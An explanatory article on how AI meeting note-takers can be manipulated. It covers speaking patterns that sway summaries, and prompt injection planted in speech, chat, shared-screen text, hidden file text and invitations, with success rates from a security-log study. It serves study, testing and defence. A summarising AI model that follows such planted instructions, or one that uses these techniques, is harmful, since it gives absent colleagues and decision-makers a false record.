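# Manipulating AI meeting summarisers: how planted content changes action items and takeaways

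## How an AI note-taker turns a meeting into a record

An AI note-taker is software that records or listens to a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary with a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Google Meet each include one. Other companies sell note-takers that join a call as an extra attendee. Some people run one on their own device, and the others on the call may not know, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026).

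The summary contains takeaways, which state a main point or decision of the meeting, and action items, which are tasks with an owner and usually a due date. Zoom recommends its summaries to invitees who joined late or missed the discussion, and those readers can't check the text against their own memory of what they missed. Thomas and Pregasen (2026) write in *AI Meeting Assistants* that, from a lawyer's perspective, talk that used to be lost when the call ended may now become a permanent, searchable record, and possibly evidence in a lawsuit.

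Such a record is worth tampering with. Planted content is anything someone puts into a meeting's speech, chat, invitation or files to change the summary. The effects it can have depend on what the software takes in and how it processes that material at each step.

### From sound to named speakers

A note-taker built into an online meeting platform uses the audio the platform already carries from every participant. For in-person meetings, Zoom offers a recorder that runs on a participant's device or on the room's equipment.

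Speech recognition software then converts the sound into text. Zoom describes this text as the base for captions, transcripts, summaries and action items, so a misheard word can end up in any of them. Names and technical terms are misheard most often. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by researchers at the note-taking company Otter.ai, gives the example of a payment-message format called pacs.008, which was transcribed as "PAX eight". The software also transcribes whatever speech reaches the microphone, whether from a person in the room or a loudspeaker, and possibly sound that the people present do not notice.

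Speaker attribution determines who said what. When each person joins from a separate account, the platform can use the account to identify the speaker. When several people share a microphone, the software has to separate the voices, a task called diarisation, and then match them to names. Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* describes this process for in-person meetings, where the host can correct the names by hand. ABC News reports that many note-takers build a voiceprint, an acoustic profile of each speaker's voice. Action items depend on attribution because, in a sentence like "I'll do it by Friday", only the speaker label identifies who owns the task.

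In some systems, another language model edits the transcript before the summariser receives it. Porada and colleagues used models to correct misheard names and jargon against a word list. When the transcript was poor, one of these models tended to summarise the text instead of correcting it, without indicating this. A transcript is therefore not always a direct record of the audio, which matters when checking a summary against it.

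### What else the summariser reads

Speech is the only input that Microsoft, Zoom and Google all document for the text of their automatic summaries. They differ on the rest.

Microsoft's automatic meeting summary, called intelligent recap, draws on the transcript and on whatever a participant shows on a shared screen, including details that nobody mentions aloud. Microsoft lists only the transcript as the source of the recap's notes and tasks, but *Intelligent meeting recap can summarize content shared on screen* (2025), a product roadmap entry marked "launched" by April 2026, adds the shared screen. Users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, get this feature by default and administrators have no setting to control it, according to itelio's *Visual Insight for intelligent recap*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers. Slides shown through PowerPoint Live also help divide the recap into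 chapters and topics. Microsoft's documentation does not list meeting chat as an input to the recap, but Copilot uses it to answer questions about a meeting, including chat from up to 24 hours before the start.

Zoom lists three inputs for its meeting summary: the speech-to-text data, the in-meeting chat and the text on a shared screen, which it extracts with optical character recognition. Brown University's guide for Zoom users describes the chat and screen text as optional. Zoom uses chat messages, other than direct ones, as extra context for the summary. Screen text is meant to correct the transcript and help with names, though it may have other effects. An earlier version of Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* also stated that the summary used only the current meeting's transcript, but the newer version omits this. Stanford University has turned the chat input off for all its meetings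 and does not let hosts turn it back on. It did this to protect sensitive information, but the setting also keeps content planted in the chat from reaching the summary that way.

Google's note-taking feature is called "take notes for me". In August 2026, its notes document began to include screenshots of presented material, which administrators can limit to recorded meetings (Google, 2026). Google does not state whether the model also uses the screenshots to write the notes. Nor does it state on the feature's help page whether the model uses chat. A separate assistant, Ask Gemini, answers a participant's private questions during the call. It draws on a much wider range of sources, which Google lists as captions, public websites, and the documents, emails and calendar entries that the participant may view.

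The table lists these inputs and who can normally write to each one. "Undocumented" means the company does not list it as an input to its automatic summary.

| Input | Teams recap | Zoom summary | Google Meet notes | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone with an open microphone, guests included |
| Meeting chat | Undocumented; Copilot answers use it | Optional | Undocumented | Anyone the host allows to post |
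| Shared screen | Yes, for Copilot users | Optional, text only | Screenshots in the document | Anyone the host allows to present, and whoever wrote the material on display |
| Files | PowerPoint Live slides, for chapters and topics | Undocumented | Undocumented; Ask Gemini answers use them | Anyone who can edit the file or send one |
| Invitation | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented; Ask Gemini answers use calendar entries | The organiser, or an outsider who sends an invitation |

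### Instructions and meeting content in one stream

The software now assembles a prompt, the text that a language model receives and responds to. Porada and colleagues print the prompts they use. The summary prompt begins by assigning the task, followed by optional context, a heading, the whole transcript, and directions about content, length and format. The prompt for action items has the same structure and contains instructions to list each task and the person responsible. The fullest version of the context includes the system's own notes from earlier meetings, a list of names and roles, a digest of recent emails, and the title and type of the meeting.

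The model receives the prompt as one long sequence of text, with the developer's instructions before and after the transcript. A heading separates the transcript from the instructions above it, but the heading is only more text and cannot prevent the model from acting on a sentence in the transcript. Developers train models to favour the developer's instructions over stray ones, but this training doesn't always work. Microsoft, Zoom and Google document their products' inputs but not their prompts, so the exact layout may differ. Any design that gives a transcript to a language model still has to deal with the risk that the model will follow instructions in it.

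Meetings make the problem harder than most documents do, because people constantly give instructions in them. "Send me the budget by Friday" is an instruction to a colleague, which a useful summariser has to record as content. "Put that in the minutes" is an instruction to whoever takes the notes, and a human secretary would probably comply, so the summariser has some reason to do the same.

Prompt injection exploits this uncertainty by planting content that a language model treats as an instruction, though the software supplied it only as material to process. Much planted content works without an instruction, such as a false remark that the model summarises as if it were true.

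### The summary and where it goes

The model's answer becomes the notes. Formats vary, and some leave little room for nuance. For example, Google has given early-access users a decisions section that labels each outcome Aligned, Needs Further Discussions, Disagreed or Shelved, so a single label distinguishes an agreement from a postponement.

The text can then reach people before anyone has checked it. Google attaches the notes to the calendar event and emails a link with a summary and suggested next steps. Google tells administrators that, by default, everyone invited from inside the organisation has access, whether or not they attended. Hosts can also give outside guests access if the administrator allows it. Zoom can email its summary and post it in the team's chat. In Teams, invited colleagues can open the recap, and an organiser or presenter can also email it to people outside the company.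 Teams drafts that email and the sender can edit it, which gives them a chance to check the text before it goes out.

Some copies are harder to see. Microsoft is previewing an audio recap that merges up to eight meetings into one spoken digest. It is also previewing a "meeting memory", a generated file that users cannot open but that Copilot can use for later answers, even after someone has deleted the transcript. The experimental system in *OSynth* similarly feeds its old notes into the next meeting's prompt, so a false line in either system can become source material for later answers or notes.

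Zoom lets customers have a summary without keeping the transcript. Zoom's *Administrative Controls* explains that the company discards the speech, screen and chat data once the summary exists, and that nobody can regenerate the summary afterwards. Microsoft scheduled a similar option for worldwide release in October 2026 (*AI meeting recap without transcript to meet compliance policies*, 2026). Organisations choose not to keep transcripts for privacy or compliance, but a participant who doubts the notes may then have only other people's memories to check them against.

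### How accurate the notes are when nobody interferes

The recent *OSynth* evaluation measures ordinary error. It used a language model to invent 160 organisations, with staff, projects, decisions and unfinished tasks. The model then wrote meetings, emails and slides based on those details, and speech synthesis turned the 2,126 meetings into 570 hours of audio. Because the facts were invented first, the researchers knew who had promised what, which is rarely possible with a real meeting. They also had models rewrite the scripts to make the dialogue less tidy than machine-written dialogue usually is. When people who work in meeting transcription compared a real excerpt with an *OSynth* one, they identified the synthetic one in 56.3% of 378 trials, where guessing would give 50%.

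Porada and colleagues then tested two systems, one built from OpenAI's models and one from Google's Gemini models, on 238 of the meetings. Each system worked first from the audio alone, then with its own notes on earlier meetings, and finally with the full context: names, voice samples, slides and emails. Adding the earlier notes made little difference on most measures.

| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, full context | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, full context |
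|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Numbers and dates recovered | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Correct owner of action item (0 to 1) | 0.485 | 0.690 | 0.069 | 0.630 |
| Quality of action-item wording (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.96 | 3.55 | 3.80 |
| Same person, same name across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The two systems' owner scores are not comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI system credit for partly correct names but required an exact match from Gemini. Gemini scored very low without context largely because it had to guess full names from sound alone. A platform that knows who has logged in probably has an easier task.

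Even so, both systems were far better at getting the words right than at identifying who owned each task. In one meeting, Darren had to deliver an enclosure design by Friday. The OpenAI system, given only the audio, assigned the task to "Ryan", though nobody in the meeting had that name. In another, it assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan", and then to "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes. With full context, it named both men correctly.

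The summaries also scored higher for coherence than for faithfulness, so good prose does not show that a record is correct. The faithfulness score measured whether the meeting or its background material supported the summary's claims, but it ignored mistakes about who said what. With full context, the OpenAI system scored 4.91 out of 5 for coherence and 3.40 for faithfulness. On eight real recorded meetings, the Gemini system scored 5.00 for coherence and 3.63 for faithfulness.

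A language model assigned the coherence, faithfulness and wording scores, and the researchers do not expect their numbers to carry over to natural recordings. They tested systems they had built themselves, not Teams, Zoom or Meet. None of the main scores counts how many action items a system missed or made up. The overall pattern, that the systems wrote fluently but were weak at identifying who owned each action item, is more trustworthy than any single score.

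On a smaller set of 50 meetings, adding the text surrounding a meeting (name lists, emails, slides and agendas) raised the OpenAI system's owner score from 0.524 to 0.752 without any voice samples. Companies that sell note-takers therefore have a good reason to feed them more of this text. This matters for manipulation because people outside the organisation holding the meeting write some of it.

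An ordinary error and a manipulation can leave the same false line in the notes. In a manipulation, someone supplied input to get that line, but readers can seldom tell this from a single summary. A tester can find out whether a method works by running the same meeting many times with the planted content and many times without it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the output changes as the attacker intended, means little without the second set of runs. One task with the wrong owner proves nothing if the system often picks wrong owners anyway. There is strong evidence that the method works if the task moves to the attacker's chosen person in most runs with the planted content and almost none without it.

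If a guest falsely claims that the team has chosen his firm, and the notes attribute the claim to him, the note-taker has worked correctly. The guest succeeds only if the notes record his claim as the team's decision.

### Who might interfere, and an invented example

Employees have the most ways to influence the notes, since they speak, post in the chat, present, and edit the shared files that assistants search. They may also control when the notes start and stop, so they could keep a discussion out of the record without planting anything. In Google Meet, any participant from the host's organisation can stop the notes at any time unless the host has reserved that control, and notes that start late do not cover what came before.

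An outside guest admitted with a working microphone can always speak, and can often use chat and share a screen. Google's help pages are inconsistent about whether a guest can also start the notes. A guest may never receive the summary, and so may not learn whether an attempt to manipulate it worked.

Someone who only sends an invitation or a file has no documented way to put content directly into the three automatic summaries. They need an employee to act, for example by showing the file on the shared screen or by asking an assistant that searches mail and calendars. The sender does not have to attend the meeting, and the employee may not suspect anything.

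The following meeting is invented. Ana chairs it, Chloe is the engineer, Dev runs finance, and Ben is a guest from a supplier that wants a contract. Ben presents his firm's offer. Dev remarks that the price fits the budget. Chloe has not yet finished a security test of the product and says that she can do so by 14 March. Ana postpones the choice of supplier until the test is complete, and nobody objects. A correct summary would read:

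> Takeaway: The team postponed choosing a supplier until Chloe finishes a security test.
>
> Action item: Chloe will finish the security test by 14 March.

A manipulator might want any of four changes to such a record:

- to add an item, such as a task for Dev to send Ben's firm a contract
- to remove one, such as the security test
- to change an owner or a date, so that the test falls to Dev or slips to May
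- to change the emphasis, so that the notes open with the price and mention the test last

Ben wants the record to show that the team chose his firm, so he needs the notes to include a false takeaway and leave out the postponement. The change of emphasis would help him less, but it would be easier to defend because every sentence in the notes would be true. He might get it just by phrasing his remarks in a way that summarisers favour.

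## Speaking so that the summariser picks it up

In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, the security specialists Evron and Schneier (2025) gave the name "AI summarisation optimisation" to speaking in ways that make a summariser more likely to include one's points. They compare it to search engine optimisation, in which people write web pages for both human readers and a ranking program. Similarly, a speaker in a meeting now addresses both colleagues and the software that writes the notes.

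Anyone who can speak in a meeting can use several techniques to get a point into the AI summary. They can use phrases that match the headings of a typical summary, such as "key takeaway" and "action item". They can also keep statements short and clear, repeat them, and contrast the favoured point with an unwelcome one ("this, not that"). Speaking early or when the meeting moves from one topic to the next may also help.

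Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* quotes Alex Dukhovny, an executive at a communications firm, as saying that workers deliberately drop keywords into conversation so that they show up in the summary. This is one executive's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

Evron and Schneier write that research confirms that the techniques work, but they report no test of their own, and no one seems to have published a test of any of the techniques on a commercial note-taker. Researchers have measured the effect of position in parliamentary debates and broadcast interviews, which are fairly similar to meetings, and the effect of repetition in customer-support and chat dialogues. The claim that cue phrases and contrast work is an inference, mostly from research on news summaries and on models that grade answers.

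### Speaking early, late or in between

There are two reasons to expect a remark's position in the transcript to affect whether the summary includes it. News reporters put the most important facts first, so a model trained on articles and their summaries can learn to keep the opening sentences, a tendency called lead bias. Language models also tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

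Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) tried to exploit lead bias in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*. Their hypothetical attacker wanted to keep a sentence out of a summary. Most speakers want to get one in, and position affects that too. They gave models sets of related news articles and checked whether the first article's opening sentences reached the summary. Then they moved that article to the end of the set without rewording it.

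Inclusion fell from 92.7% to 21.7% with OpenAI's early chatbot model GPT-3.5, from 91.5% to 19.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and from 94.9% to 11.9% with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Wording mattered much less. When the researchers paraphrased the opening sentences without moving them, GPT-3.5 still included them 83.5% of the time.

These results are mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and news doesn't represent meetings well, since a meeting may open with greetings and reach its decision near the end. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) later found a weaker but related pattern in long texts. They tested six collections, mostly of news and scientific papers, and found that summaries were often more faithful to the beginning and end than to the middle. A remark from the middle of a meeting may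 therefore be distorted in the notes even if it isn't left out.

*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that all the base models it tested neglected evidence from the middle of a text, while the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text in every collection but one. This gives some reason to doubt that the middle simply matters less.

The evidence for speech is mixed. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older or small models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. They divided each interview into thirds. Depending on the model, only 4.0% to 6.1% of the summaries were clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle one. But the transcripts were at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words)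 long, so the models had little chance to overlook the middle.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) comes closest to measuring how models summarise a long meeting. The researchers took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates and had five models each summarise every debate. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. A speaker scored badly if the summary left them out or attributed their views to someone else.

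They fitted a curve relating this score to when in the debate a person spoke. The table gives the scores their published coefficients imply for a plain, one-step summary. Higher is better, and 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | First speaker | Speaker halfway through | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
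| Phi-4 (Microsoft, small) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (Google, small) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

It would have been better to speak early with the two Claude models and last with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, while the choice between early and last made little difference with GPT-5. A speaker who doesn't know which model writes the notes can only conclude that speaking in the middle is a bad choice. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order, but summarising the speeches separately before merging the summaries reduced it.

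A parliamentary debate still differs from a project meeting. Most speeches are prepared, speakers rarely interrupt one another, and nobody assigns tasks at the end.

Newer models may have less of this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document between five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer were almost unaffected by position. However, the question told the models what to look for. A summariser has to select from the whole meeting without a question to guide it, so recent models may still leave a remark from the middle out of the notes even though they can find it.

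There is even less evidence that speaking at a transition works. It might work in a system that divides the meeting into chapters and summarises each one, because a remark at a boundary would come first or last in its chapter. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Saying it again

People return to the points they care about, so repetition can be a sign of importance. In *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023) tested whether models treat a repeated line as important even when it isn't. In customer-support conversations and chats between friends, they inserted a request to repeat something and a reply that paraphrased the earlier line.

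The additions contained no new information. Human annotators checked a sample of dialogues with this and other alterations, and judged that the original summary still fitted 97.5% of them. But the models were more likely to include a line in the summary if it was repeated. In one example, a support agent explained a train delay, and the summary included the explanation. After the researchers repeated a different line, the summary used that line instead.

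A summary has limited room, so someone who wants to remove an item from the notes may be able to crowd it out by repeating something else, without mentioning the item.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the techniques, but it is old. Three of the five models had between 220 and 568 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the dialogues were much shorter than an hour-long meeting. The two models trained to follow general instructions, which are more like today's chatbots, were affected more than the other three, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and long transcripts.

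Repetition also affects the people who might catch planted content. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the others, whether or not they were true. A colleague who has heard a claim several times may therefore be less likely to question it in the notes.

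### Using the summary's own headings

A summariser usually has instructions to produce takeaways and action items. If a speaker begins a remark with "the action item is", the model doesn't need to work out whether they were making a commitment or thinking aloud. This is probably the most plausible of the techniques, but nobody seems to have tested it by adding such a phrase to a meeting transcript and measuring the difference.

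The nearest evidence on phrasing concerns models used as judges to grade other models' answers. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program that edits the style of an answer, such as its length or tone, while keeping its meaning. It submits each new version to the judge and uses the score to learn which edits help. Within 25 attempts, it raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

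So wording can change how a model rates content even when the meaning stays the same. But grading an answer differs from selecting lines for a summary. The program also received a score after each attempt, whereas a speaker gets one attempt per meeting and sees the result later, if at all. Each judge had its own weaknesses, so edits that worked on one did not readily work on another.

Whether a speaker can learn what a note-taker tends to include depends on how consistent its choices are. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this partly on 90 real transcripts of product design, research and political meetings, averaging about 10,800 words. The researchers asked models for summaries of 10 to 200 words, reasoning that a model with less room will drop the least important material first, and then checked which facts remained.

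The models were fairly consistent about which individual facts they included. Over five runs on the same transcript, agreement was around 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the study, models from different companies also had broadly similar priorities. A model's ratings of how important topics were gave a less reliable guide to what it put in its summaries. An employee could therefore learn more about the summariser's habits by reading the notes of a weekly meeting than by asking the assistant how it works.

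The results support the idea that people can learn what a summariser tends to include. They do not show that cue phrases make a difference, because the researchers did not vary anyone's phrasing. Together with the work on judges, the results suggest that knowledge of which topics get into the notes may carry over from one product to another, but wording tricks may not.

### Keeping it short and drawing a contrast

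There is little evidence that brevity alone helps a speaker get into the summary. Gupta's team found that models preferred long utterances to short ones, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave higher scores to longer answers. But a short, self-contained sentence is easy to copy into a summary, so a speaker could combine the two by taking a long turn made up of short sentences.

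A contrast might also work because it ranks two facts, as in Evron and Schneier's example: "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun." A summariser that keeps the whole sentence keeps the ranking. If it keeps only the first half, it leaves out the cost overrun.

No study seems to have tested this directly, but there is evidence that summarisers alter emphasis without any encouragement. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found in *Frame In, Frame Out* that news summaries from 27 models often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than summaries written by people. In the broadcast interviews that Alessa and colleagues used, between 22% and 26% of summaries had a different overall tone from the original, most often changing from negative to neutral.

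Neither study shows that a speaker can control how the summary changes what was said. The second suggests that an engineer's warning may be milder in the summary than when she gave it, which would help anyone who wanted it to sound minor.

### Ben's version of the meeting

In the invented meeting, Ana postpones choosing a supplier until Chloe has finished a security test. Suppose first that Ben speaks plainly. He describes the offer, thanks everyone and says he will wait to hear from them.

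Now suppose Ben has read about AI summarisation optimisation. He opens his presentation with "The key point of our offer is the price." When Dev says that it fits the budget, Ben repeats, "So the price fits the budget." After Ana postpones the choice, just before the next topic, he adds, "The open point is the security test, not the price. As an action item, I'll send Dev our contract terms."

Nothing he says is false, provided that he does send the terms. The notes might then read:

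> Takeaway: The supplier's price fits the budget, and the security test is the remaining issue.
>
> Action item: Ben will send Dev the contract terms.
>
> Action item: Chloe will finish the security test by 14 March.

Every line of this is also true, but Ana's decision is missing. A manager who missed the meeting could easily think that the team had settled on Ben's firm and was waiting for a last check. Dev never asked for the contract terms in the first action item, and they add to that impression because people often exchange terms after choosing a supplier.

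### Testing whether the remarks made the difference

These notes are invented, and a real summariser might have recorded the postponement anyway, or left it out even when Ben spoke plainly. Only repeated runs with and without his remarks can show whether they change the summary.

In this paired test, the tester prepares two transcripts that differ only in Ben's remarks and summarises both with the same model, prompt and settings. Before looking at any results, the tester defines the target item, which here could be a takeaway that mentions the price and omits the postponement. Someone who doesn't know which transcript each summary came from then marks whether it contains the target item.

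Suppose the target item appears in 14 of 20 runs (70%) with the planted remarks and in 3 of 20 (15%) without them. The 15% is ordinary error, so the planted remarks raise the rate by an estimated 55 percentage points.

With only 20 runs of each version, chance could account for part of the difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval is:

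(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*]

With rates of 0.70 and 0.15 and 20 runs of each version, the difference is 0.55 ± 0.25, or roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. The remarks almost certainly had an effect on this transcript, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 runs of each version and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about ±11 points.

To find out whether the remarks would work in other meetings, the tester needs many different transcripts, not just more runs on the same one. The tester should calculate the difference for each transcript before averaging, so that 1,000 summaries of a single meeting aren't mistaken for a very large study.

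The design can also test each technique separately. To test position, the tester moves a remark without changing its wording. To test a cue phrase, the tester compares "The action item is that I'll send the terms" with "I'll send the terms" at the same point. A third version, with neutral remarks of the same length as the planted ones, can help show whether any extra talk from Ben would have changed the notes.

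Many commercial note-takers do not let a tester paste in a transcript. The tester can instead play the same recorded meeting into repeated test calls, although each run will then also include variation from speech recognition.

### Where clear speaking ends

Much of what Evron and Schneier describe is also good advice for speaking to people. One reader commented on the copy of *AI Summarization Optimization* (2025) on Schneier's blog that speakers already kept their points short and repeated them so that the audience would remember them.

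Another commenter, OldScribe, spent years taking minutes at quarrelsome faculty meetings. At the end of each agenda item, OldScribe would say aloud which takeaway, key points and action items were going into the minutes. People rarely argued about the minutes afterwards. OldScribe now uses Zoom's summary as a first draft, but still makes these statements explicitly for the minutes and repeats them if the majority doesn't agree. OldScribe also posts the recording and transcript so anyone can check.

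OldScribe tries to state what the group decided, tells the group that the statement is for the record, and gives people a chance to correct it, while Ben is trying to get a record that the group would probably reject if they saw it next to a fair one. A list of suspicious wording would not tell them apart, because they use much the same phrases, and neither would checking whether each sentence is true.

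So a reasonable test of manipulation is whether the people in the meeting would accept the resulting line as a fair account, and whether the speaker relied on their not noticing it. In one of Evron and Schneier's sample sentences, the speaker says that "our takeaway" is alignment, which is harmless if the team agrees but manipulative if the speaker knows that it doesn't. In another, the speaker blames a delay on supply chain disruption, and saying so clearly helps everyone if that was the cause.

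Applying the test in the room is harder. Each of Ben's remarks is true, so Ana and Chloe have no reason to object, and the damage only appears once the summariser has chosen what to include. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of consent. Ana's best response is to use cue phrases openly herself, since they should work for her if they work for Ben. She could say, "The decision is that we have postponed choosing a supplier until the security test is finished."

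Some people also have a good reason to phrase their points for the summariser. Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less accurately, even when working from official English translations. Someone whose points are often left out of the notes is not cheating by labelling them as action items. Evron and Schneier expect colleagues to disapprove of obvious attempts to game the software, and they suggest giving less weight to high-signal phrases as a possible defence. Either response could penalise OldScribe, or a person who only wants accurate notes.

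### What changes when software takes the minutes

In *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, Michael Rowe says that the essay describes an old form of power. He realised years ago that whoever takes and circulates the notes controls the narrative of the meeting, because the notes become the reference for what people decided and who has to act. People have also long competed over agendas, speaking time and terminology. In Rowe's view, automation makes these dynamics more technical, less visible and easier to repeat across many meetings. He therefore thinks organisations should govern them with social norms and policies as well as technical safeguards, rather than expect to abolish them.

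Rowe is right that human minutes were never neutral. A secretary who wanted to help Ben could have written a misleading takeaway without any effort from him. But Rowe's account leaves out that AI note-takers change who can influence the record. A team chooses its human minute-taker and can ask that person to explain a line. With an AI note-taker, anyone who speaks has some influence, including a salesman who would never have been allowed to write the minutes. A human secretary would also know that Ben was selling something and might discount what he said.

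Rowe argues that once people understand the patterns, they can use them in every meeting. This is plausible within one organisation that uses one product, particularly since models are fairly consistent about what they include, but less plausible across products. The Claude models and the two small models in the parliamentary study favoured opposite ends of the debate, and a company can replace the model behind its note-taker without telling the people who had learned how the old one worked.

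Rowe doesn't discuss one advantage of automation, which is that it makes Ben's influence on the minutes easier to test. A model can easily write the minutes 20 times, with and without his remarks, but only if the organisation has kept the transcript. A secretary couldn't repeat the task this way because they would remember the meeting.

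## Planting instructions in speech, chat, invitations and files

Ben's remarks about the price affect the notes only if the summariser selects them. For more control, he could try to tell the software what to write, which is called prompt injection. His remarks might crowd out Ana's decision, but with an instruction he could ask the model to omit the decision or replace it with another. However, an instruction is harder to explain away if somebody finds it.

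### How planted text reaches the summary

A planted instruction changes the notes only if four conditions are met. The text must enter the prompt, which depends on what the product takes in. It must stay readable through transcription, text extraction and any automatic editing. The model must follow the instruction rather than report or ignore it. Finally, the change must remain after any later processing, such as merging summaries of different parts of the meeting.

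An attempt can fail at any of these steps, and notes without the planted content don't show which one. A tester who plants a chat message should first check that the summariser can read the chat, for example by posting a harmless fact that nobody mentions aloud and looking for it in the notes. Otherwise the tester might conclude that the model resists manipulation when the chat input was just switched off.

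Ben can plant an instruction in speech by addressing the note-taker aloud, and the model receives it as another line of his dialogue. Everyone else in the meeting hears it too. They would probably object to an obvious command, but might not notice a polite request to put something in the minutes. Speech also loses formatting such as line breaks, so it suits an instruction in plain words better than one that imitates the layout of a document.

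Chat keeps the text as the sender typed it, including line breaks and symbols. In Zoom, a message to the whole meeting can reach the summary if the customer has left the chat input on. Everyone can read the message, but people watching a presentation may miss it, and a message sent in the last seconds of a call may go unread. In Teams, chat is not a documented source for the recap, but a planted message could still make Copilot answer wrongly when someone asks what the team decided, even though the notes are correct.

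Instructions planted in text on a shared screen work only if the software can read them. It may be able to read small print at the bottom of a slide, but probably not white text on a white background. The presenter may not know the text is there. For example, Ana might be showing a proposal that Ben's firm wrote.

Hidden text is more dangerous when an assistant opens the file itself. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to Copilot's model, so the model can read white text as easily as black.

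An outsider can also put text in the description field of an invitation. The text reaches assistants that search the calendar rather than the automatic summaries, and it can stay in the invitation until somebody asks the assistant a question.

### Commands, false authority and imitation

A plain command tells the model to disregard its instructions and do something else. This used to work well. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise a document containing a planted instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of summarising. Planted instructions could also make it write biased summaries. The wording of such commands is now so familiar that developers train models to resist it.

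A false claim of authority can make the model more likely to comply. The planted text may claim to come from an administrator or the host, or cite a company policy that doesn't exist. In a meeting, Ben could write as though he were responsible for the minutes. If the prompt includes the author of each chat message, the model may be able to identify Ben as a guest. But it would also need information about who is allowed to direct the notes, which a transcript rarely contains.

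An attacker can imitate the structure of the prompt without including a command. The planted text looks like the end of the transcript followed by a finished summary. The model cannot tell for certain whether a boundary in the prompt is real or copied, so it may treat the meeting as over and the summary as already worked out, then write notes that agree with it. An honest recap that a participant pastes into the chat before everyone leaves is an innocent version of this.

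The three kinds can overlap, and each can use the cue phrases that might get an ordinary remark into the notes. Evron and Schneier write that models have particular trouble telling instructions from content when the phrasing resembles such cues.

### A test on security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) give the most useful comparison of these methods in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, where they test them on security logs. A security log records events on a company's network, such as website requests or sign-in attempts. An intruder writes part of this log, because the software stores the user names, web addresses and other text the intruder sends. Ben is in a similar position when a note-taker records what he says and types.

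The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. For each task, they generated 200 entries, of which 120 described attacks and 80 were harmless. They added planted text to one field of each malicious entry. They used four kinds of planted text: plain commands, false authority, imitated structure, and commands with a prefix that made them look like encoded text. They tested each kind on each task under four levels of protection, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious entries in each.

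With no defence, the log fields went into the prompt unchanged. The basic defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Another version added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords before the model saw them. The last version kept the tags but not the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of several prewritten answers.

For summaries, an attack succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the intrusion or wrongly concluded that the entry was harmless. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

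| Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Command made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The margins of error are about 7 to 9 percentage points for the main results, so chance can't explain the large differences between the kinds of planted text in the tests without a defence. Pandey and Bhujang do not explain why plain commands worked more often with the keyword filter than without it.

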